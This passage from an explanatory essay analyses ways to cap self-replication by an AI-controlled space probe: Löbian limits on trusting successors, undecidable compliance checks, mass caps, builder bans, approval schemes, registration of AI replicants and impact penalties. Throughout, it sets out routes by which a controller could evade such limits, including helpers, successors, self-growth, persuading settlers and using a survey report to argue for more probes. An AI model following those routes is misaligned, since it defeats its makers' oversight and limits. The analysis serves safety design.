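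Some routes involve no new machine. The controller could load different software into an old helper, so Hudson's account covers agents that an AI modifies as well as those it creates. The controller could also leave a finished probe switched off for someone else to start. The clause doesn't cover settlers who build probes because the controller persuaded them to, since the controller built neither the settlers nor the probes.

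### Trusting a successor

A controller that follows the clause strictly would build a machine only if it could prove that the machine complies. The proof is short for a surveyor without tools. It is much harder for a successor that will design its own machines, because the controller can't examine all those designs in advance. The controller would have to prove that whenever the successor finds a proof that a machine complies, the machine really does comply.

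Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. It introduces "tiling" agents, whose decision systems approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, like identical tiles repeating across a floor. The straightforward way to build them runs into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. If a sufficiently strong proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P.

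Let P be "the successor's new machine complies", and suppose that the controller's system proves "if P is provable, then P".

1. Take a sentence G that means "if G is provable, then P". Logicians can construct such self-referring sentences.
2. Suppose G is provable. Then the system can prove "if G is provable, then P". It can also prove that G is provable, so it can prove P.
3. By the assumption of trust, P is therefore true.
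4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if G is provable, then P. This is what G means, so the system has now proved G.
5. Since G is provable, P follows.

The argument works for any P, so a controller that trusted every proof in its own system could prove both that any given machine complies and that it doesn't. *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises this "Löbian obstacle" by saying that agents are inconsistent if they trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning.

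The controller can consistently trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor can trust only a still weaker one, so the chain eventually ends. This is a serious defect for designers who want an AI that keeps improving itself. In a probe, it could almost serve as a limit on generations, like Ellery's shortening tail, although even the last machine could still build anything simple enough to check directly.

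*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that are meant to avoid the weakening. Each is an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set strength of reasoning. The paper also mentions a simpler option, which is to forbid the second agent to act and use it only to find proofs. On a probe, this would be a successor that designs machines but never builds them.

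According to *Embedded Agency*, the results so far cover only limited kinds of decision-making, such as an agent that accepts any outcome above a threshold. A copy limit, which a plan either meets or breaks, fits this kind of decision-making better than the rest of the makers' objective, which rewards every additional survey. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same inconsistency in the standard logics of knowledge and belief when agents can reason about themselves, and it proposes two logics that avoid it.

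A real controller would probably judge a successor on evidence, as engineers do. This avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem but leaves some doubt, and the makers would have to decide how much to allow. Soares and colleagues warn against requiring an AI to pass on its shutdown behaviour "at all costs", since it might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could shut down. A probe with such a rule might be so occupied with these checks that it never surveys anything.

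### What no inspector can decide

An inspector could check the designs instead, but Cohen proved in his work on computer viruses that no test can always recognise whether a program will spread. Nayebi's Proposition 4 gives a similar result for agents that break the corrigibility conditions.

No checker can always decide whether an agent will ever break the conditions. For any program, one can build an agent that runs it, does nothing else in the meantime, and breaks the conditions if the program finishes. A checker that could judge every such agent could therefore decide whether any program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

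An inspector who simulates an agent for long enough will eventually see a violation if one is coming, but no number of years without a violation proves that none will come. Nayebi also shows that a more powerful checker wouldn't solve this problem. Even a scheme in which AIs help people oversee other AIs, for example by debating each other, can't answer some questions about agents that can use the same scheme.

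Checking is easier if the inspector considers only the next H steps. According to Nayebi's Proposition 5, a checker can then work in a reasonable time by running the agent repeatedly and counting violations, without learning the agent's private data. The proposition claims that the checker recognises agents with no chance of a violation, but the proof doesn't establish this. Its checker passes an agent if the estimated frequency of violations is below one in four. This separates agents that always break the conditions within H steps from agents that never do, but an agent that breaks them one time in ten would pass. Finding rare violations takes many more runs. For a 95 percent chance of seeing a violation that occurs once in a million runs, the inspector needs about three million runs.

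A check with a horizon also misses anything that happens after it. Nayebi envisions tests covering thousands of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, while a probe may work for thousands of years. The makers could close this gap by designing every machine to wear out by the end of the period they have checked. This would prevent any violation planned for later, as long as the mechanism that wears the machine out is reliable.

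Physics limits how far ahead a checker would have to look, but the limit is too distant to be useful. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* starts from estimates that the universe can hold no more than 10^120 bits and proposes a logic for AI that is both consistent and complete in such a world. A machine with finite memory must eventually stop or repeat itself, so in principle a checker could follow it to the end. But 400 bits of memory already have about 10^120 possible states, and a probe's computer would have billions of bits.

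### Choosing designs that can be checked

These results rule out a checker that judges every possible design correctly, but the makers don't need one. They can use a checker that answers "compliant", "not compliant" or "undecided", and forbid the controller to build anything that isn't rated compliant. Such a checker can be built so that it never approves a bad design, but it will also turn away harmless machines whose designs are too complicated to judge.

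No method can decide for every program whether it finishes, but a program that counts to ten and stops obviously does. The builder chooses the design, so it can choose one with an easy proof. Examples are a surveying machine with its program in read-only memory and no assembly tools, and a digging machine that follows a fixed list of movements, none of which joins two parts together.

Nayebi gives three ways to handle undecidability: restrict agents to a class that a checker can decide, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on incentives, detection and response. The extended version sets aside the first because people are unlikely to accept such a restriction. That prediction is fair for software that thousands of companies write, but it applies much less to a probe, whose makers can choose before launch what the controller may build.

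A probe needs a controller that can handle star systems nobody has seen, and this flexibility makes the controller hard to check. If the makers allow only machines they can check, the controller can have any number of surveyors and diggers but probably can't build a successor as capable as itself, so the mission ends when the first controller breaks down.

Even a correct proof covers only the machine and surroundings it describes. For example, a proof that a surveying machine can't build anything usually assumes that nobody will attach an arm to it.

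## Limits on totals, permitted products and approval

A copy limit, an inheritance clause and a compliance check all require someone to classify each new machine. The makers could avoid much of that work by limiting something they can weigh or list before launch, such as how much matter the probes may use or which products they may build.

### A cap on what the probes use

Suppose a probe weighs 1,000 tonnes and the makers want at most ten copies. They could rule that the first probe and all its descendants may together weigh no more than 11,000 tonnes. The controller then has to keep a running total but doesn't have to judge whether each product is a copy. Near-copies, excavators and crates of unassembled parts all count by weight. A cycle of factories and probes doesn't get around the cap, because both count toward it, and neither does changing the design every round. The cap also fits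 Hall's view, on the Foresight Institute's site, that self-replication is a poor criterion for judging risk.

The cap has to cover all the machines together. Freitas and Merkle quote Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", in which automatic factories go on consuming the Earth's raw materials after a war. Each factory is allowed to work only in its own area, but nothing limits the network as a whole.

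Even a cap on the population's total mass doesn't directly limit the number of machines. The same 11,000 tonnes would make 11 million one-kilogram probes, if probes that small could work. Makers who want to save raw materials might not mind, but this would worry makers who fear that one machine in a million will lose its copy limit.

They also have to define what counts as using matter. If only finished machines count, the controller can dig up a million tonnes of rock and leave most of it as slag, but if all the rock it moves counts, nudging one asteroid could exhaust the allowance. Energy caps have similar problems. A cap on total energy eventually stops the surveying too, and a cap on power allows any number of machines if they work slowly enough.

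A cap on star systems works differently, because it limits the score itself. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) recommend giving an AI with a penalty in its objective a main goal with a maximum that it can easily come close to. Otherwise a large enough gain could outweigh any penalty. If the makers allow only ten systems, S can't exceed 10, and a hundred machines score hardly more than ten machines do.

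Spare probes raise the expected score slightly because some probes fail. If each probe succeeds nine times in ten, one probe per system gives an expected score of 9, two give 9.9 and three give 9.99. The gain shrinks but never reaches zero, so the controller keeps building spares. A penalty of 0.01 points per 1,000 tonnes would stop it at two probes per system, because the third set of ten would add 0.09 points and incur a penalty of 0.1. Without the cap on systems, such a small penalty would stop almost nothing. The drawback of the cap is that the survey ends after ten systems.

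### Whose mass counts

Other agents may use the same matter. Suppose settlers at one star mine a million tonnes of metal over the period the cap covers. As with any impact penalty, the makers have to choose a baseline. If they count all the matter used since launch, the settlers' mining uses up the cap, and the controller gains by stopping it. If they count only the extra matter the settlers use because of the probe, the controller has to predict how much the settlers would have mined without it. A one percent error in that forecast is 10,000 tonnes, nearly the whole cap.

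Joint work is harder still. Say the probe supplies ore and the settlers supply a foundry, and together they build a 1,000-tonne machine that neither could have built alone. The makers would do better to count the whole machine against the probe's cap, even though counting half seems fair. If the tonnage were split equally, recruiting nine partners would cut the probe's share to 100 tonnes, so the controller could get ten times as much machinery out of the same cap.

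The designers also have to decide when things made from the probe's metal stop counting toward the cap. If they stop counting once the probe sells the metal, the controller can get around the cap by selling iron to settlers who build probes with it. If they always count, the cap also includes every house the settlers build from that iron, and a rival could use up the cap by buying metal.

### A scarce ingredient

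A material shortage can cap the total number of machines without anyone having to count them. Ellery and Eiben's supply switches on the Moon would stop every machine that needs the missing material, whatever it is called. Their second switch, on asteroid metals, would stop the electronics as well as the motors, because the planned computers use vacuum tubes with tungsten cathodes and nickel anodes. The same supply also provides the tool steel and the ferrite magnets.

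A limited ingredient can restrict growth in a production cycle even if only one type of machine needs it. If factories need it and probes don't, no new factories can be built once it runs out, and the existing ones can add probes only at a steady rate. But repairs use the same supply, so a probe that has run out can't replace its worn motors.

The limit applies to a successor only if the successor also needs the ingredient. If the first probe carries 50 kilograms and each machine needs five, there is enough for ten machines. A successor design that needs only five grams allows 10,000, and one that replaces the permanent magnets with coils of wire might need none. Since every extra machine adds to S, the controller has a reason to look for such designs.

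The *Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology*, which Freitas and Merkle helped to draft, recommend safety measures that include dependence on artificial "vitamins" found in no natural environment. This suits a simple device that can't make the vitamin, but a controller with a universal constructor could probably build a chemical plant and make it. If the device depended on a scarce element instead, chemistry couldn't produce it, but an element that is scarce at one star may be plentiful at the next.

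### A ban on builders

The makers could forbid the controller to build any machine that can itself build. This would rule out production cycles and capable successors, because both require machines that can build. The controller would have to judge which machines count as builders. A surveyor without tools is easy to classify, but a repair robot is hard, because it joins parts together and a few of them with enough spares could assemble a probe. If the makers ban repair robots too, every surveyor has to last without repairs.

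A ban on builders also removes most of the reason for sending a self-replicating probe. If the first probe built one surveyor a month and sent each to a different star, reaching all 100 billion stars would take more than eight billion years, compared with Tipler's estimate of 300 million years for probes that copy themselves. The first probe would have to keep working all that time, because any replacement would be a builder and so would be banned. Ellery and Eiben dismissed their own version of the ban, a single central factory, as impractical for a similar reason.

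Narrowing the ban to copying alone would remove most of its force. *Realization*, the part of the 1980 NASA study on how to get such a factory built, describes the main advantage of self-replicating systems as the ability of a small "seed" to quickly give people the capacity for any desired task at almost any remote location. A mission to unknown stars needs that breadth. But a machine that can build whatever the mission turns out to need can also build another builder, so its makers can't keep the first ability and remove the second.

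Even under a strict ban, the first probe can enlarge itself. Freitas and Merkle recount that the NASA team distinguished "unit replication", in which a machine makes a separate copy, from "unit growth", in which a factory expands. If the probe starts with one arm and doubles its arms each round, it has 1,024 after ten rounds without having built a new machine. It can also persuade or pay settlers to build probes, since the ban covers only what the controller builds.

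### A list of permitted products

A closed list allows only products the makers approved before launch, such as three kinds of surveyor, a digger, a fuel tank and ten probes. A copy limit needs a test for similar designs, because the controller can get around it by building a machine that doesn't match the original. With a list, the controller has to match an approved design, so the makers can demand an exact match. For example, a new serial number takes a machine out of a literal copy count but makes a listed product forbidden. The makers still need to allow for different alloys, though the controller gains little from that tolerance.

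The makers can also check the whole list at once. For forty products, they can work out the production matrix and remove products until its largest eigenvalue is below 1. Hall's fabricator and assembler can't replicate separately, but together they form a factory that copies itself, so the makers would have to remove one from the list or fix how many of each the controller may build. The ten probes also need a fixed number and a rule that they share one allowance.

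Sitaker (2016), in *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, recommends a pair of robots that can build only each other, because they can't multiply unless both building programs and all the materials are available at once. This is a sensible precaution when people keep the two programs apart, but a probe's controller would have both.

Lists of permitted products work best where the products are known and the factory stays in one place. Freitas and Merkle suggest that medical devices for use inside the body should never replicate. Replicating factories would make the devices in a controlled environment, and doctors would implant and later remove them. Devices without replicating equipment would also be smaller and simpler.

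A list of permitted products can be too narrow for a distant probe. If its asteroid turns out to be loose rubble, and the listed digger needs solid rock, the probe can't design another. Adding a general-purpose tool to the list solves this but allows the kind of builder that the list was meant to exclude. The controller could also use listed products in unplanned ways, for example by fitting spare arms to itself or sending settlers persuasive messages through a surveyor's radio. The list must also cover software, since a new program can turn a repair robot into a builder of probes.

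### Asking first

The makers could let the controller propose new designs and wait for permission. This keeps the flexibility that a list of permitted products removes, but a probe 1,000 light-years away would wait 2,000 years for each answer, four times the 500 years that Kowald's probes need to copy themselves.

The makers might also stop answering. If silence counts as refusal, the mission stops at the first unexpected asteroid, but if it counts as approval after a fixed wait, a broken receiver lets the controller build anything. The makers could send a trusted machine along to make the decisions, but the limit would then depend on that machine's judgment.

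Requiring approval for anything *new* doesn't cover exact copies, because the makers have already approved the design. It also doesn't cover a production cycle once they have approved each type of machine in it, and it lets the probe add more arms of an approved kind. Requiring approval for every machine would cover these cases, but the makers would have to decide on each one separately.

On the Moon, Sitaker suggests, people could make manufacturing depend on their approval by filling the robots' ore bucket, carrying parts from one robot to the next, or installing a fuse that starts each finished robot. He notes that digging is the step most likely to harm nearby people and buildings, and so the one people would most like to leave to machines. People could also use a *broadcast architecture*, in which machines build only while they receive instructions from outside. Freitas and Merkle describe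 this as "inherently safe". That description fits simple machines that can't design anything themselves, but a probe's controller could record the instructions or write its own, and would have to do one or the other if it were too far away to wait for them.

### Registering every replicant

Distance from the people who approve their actions isn't a problem for software agents, but there may be thousands of requests to approve. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026), a legal proposal, sets out a scheme for such agents called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It uses the word *replicant* for any AI agent that another AI agent creates, whether a copy or a subagent with a different function. An agent therefore can't escape the rule on replicants by changing the design or purpose of what it creates.

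Each replicant is registered when it is created, under the agent that created it, so that it can be traced to a legally responsible person or company. The owner decides beforehand whether an agent may create others, for what purpose, how many, over how many generations and on which computers. Software checks each creation against those terms before it happens. If the owner withdraws an agent's authority, all the replicants below it lose theirs too. In 2000, the Foresight Guidelines had already called for replicating systems to leave audit trails.

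Any per-agent limit starts afresh in each replicant, so AULA also sets ceilings for the whole collection, including one on how many requests it may send to the responsible person. Blycha and colleagues worry that people who review too many requests start approving them by reflex. If a collection exceeds its permitted rate, the software narrows what the agents may do or suspends further replication. No agent may approve a request from a replicant it created, and each approval covers only the exact act specified in the request.

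The scheme depends on other parties to enforce it. A bank or an airline would refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, and contracts between companies could extend the replication terms to each other's agents. Blycha and colleagues concede that nothing in AULA stops someone from copying an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, onto hardware outside the scheme. AULA only reduces what such a copy can obtain. They have not yet measured how much harm the combined safeguards prevent, but they plan to do so with simulations.

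A probe would lose most of this protection, because it can mine an asteroid without credentials. The definition also has a gap, because Blycha and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that uses AI to choose actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. A factory with a fixed program doesn't qualify, so it isn't a replicant. Spending limits might still restrict the factory if its controller has to buy materials, but a probe that mines its own materials doesn't have to buy them.

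### Changing the world as little as possible

Armstrong and Levinstein propose an impact penalty that subtracts μR from an AI's score for its task, where R measures the AI's impact and μ (mu) is the penalty's weight. The baseline is a world in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. To make that world realistic, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. One version of R, the measure that tracks billions of facts about the world, is

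R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

V is one combination of values for those facts, X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The maximum is over all combinations. If some combination has a probability of 0.001 without the AI and 0.4 with it, R is at least 0.399.

This would replace a copy limit if the facts included conditions at other stars. A Galaxy full of probes looks very different from an empty one, whether copies, factories or subagents filled it. This approach would avoid the need to define a copy, though the controller would have to predict both worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein use "don't fill the universe with self-replicating probes" as an example of a rule that a low-impact AI might derive for itself.

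Another version asks the AI to leave no trace. If no record survives of a person who may have lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner who receives more and more data about a later moment and tries to work out whether the AI was ever on. The measure is the share of the data that the reasoner needs before one answer becomes ten times as well supported as the other. (They put this share into the formula as R, but it is larger for a harmless AI, so a working penalty would have to rise as the share falls.)

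The suggested test covers perhaps the next fifty years. In that time, one of Kowald's probes would travel half a light-year and build nothing, so the test would hardly distinguish a probe that will fill the Galaxy from one that will make ten copies. To tell them apart, the makers would have to predict millions of years ahead, and such predictions are much less reliable.

A low-impact requirement can also rule out the mission, because the survey results would change what people at home know and do. Armstrong and Levinstein fear that even the news that an AI had done something could have large effects. There might then be no safe value of μ, because the AI would either do nothing or do too much. They propose exempting the AI's output from the impact measure by comparing only worlds in which the same message appears. A backup device that sends random messages would make it possible for that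 message to appear without the AI. They call the exempted output an "unsafe output channel" because the message can contain anything. A probe's survey report could include drawings of a probe and a persuasive case for building more.

They also suggest exempting a successful result. In their example, people pick one of a thousand stocks at random unless an AI picks for them, and later announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. Without the AI, the chance that they announce a win is one in a thousand. The AI is allowed to make that announcement much more likely, as long as the world otherwise looks like one in which the random pick happened to win.

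The makers of a probe could adapt this by installing a simple backup program that, if the controller never starts, builds exactly ten copies and surveys ten systems. They would compare worlds in which ten surveys arrive. The controller would be penalized for leaving the Galaxy in a different state than ten ordinary probes would. This comes close to the original limit without defining a copy. But useful departures from the backup's plan would also be penalized, so the makers would gain little from the controller's intelligence beyond a better chance of success.

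Several low-impact AIs can have a large impact together. A single one would refuse to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, because saving the Earth is a large change. Armstrong and Levinstein describe two AIs that each care only about worlds in which the other is off. One supplies the horizontal coordinate for a laser that could deflect the asteroid, and the other supplies the vertical one. Each expects the beam to miss. Armstrong and Levinstein intend this as a way to get useful work done, but they also warn that many low-impact AIs could add up to a large impact nobody wanted. A penalty on the first probe covers all its descendants, but makers who launch several probes would need a shared baseline for all of them.

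The penalty also depends on the AI's own probability estimates. An AI committed to low impact should pass that commitment on to its successor. Armstrong and Levinstein don't find this argument fully reassuring, because the successor might calculate its probabilities differently and get a smaller R for the same damage.

### The limits compared

In the table, "growth" means a machine enlarges itself without building a separate one, and "delegation" means getting agents the controller did not build, such as settlers, to do the building. "Partly" means the rule limits the route only in some respects or under some conditions. All the rows assume that every machine able to build obeys the same rule.

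The ordinary copy limit restarts in each new machine, so it only partly limits even direct copying. Ellery's counter covers later generations but counts only copying. A shared allowance that counts every builder stops cycles and successors from multiplying, but it does not cover surveyors or factories that expand. The mass cap limits the machines' total weight but not their number, and a cap on star systems limits how far they spread but not how many there are in each system.

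| Limit | Direct copies | Helpers | Production cycles | Successors | Growth | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies "of yourself" | Partly | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Counter in the hardware | Holds | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Shared allowance of ten builders | Holds | Partly | Holds | Holds | Open | Open |
| Cap on total mass | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Partly |
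| Cap on star systems | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Scarce ingredient | Holds | Partly | Partly | Open | Partly | Open |
| Ban on builders | Holds | Partly | Holds | Holds | Open | Open |
| List of permitted products | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Partly | Open |
| Approval of each new design | Open | Holds | Partly | Holds | Open | Open |
| AULA registration and ceilings | Holds | Partly | Partly | Holds | Partly | Partly |
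| Low impact, compared with never starting | Holds | Holds | Holds | Partly | Holds | Partly |
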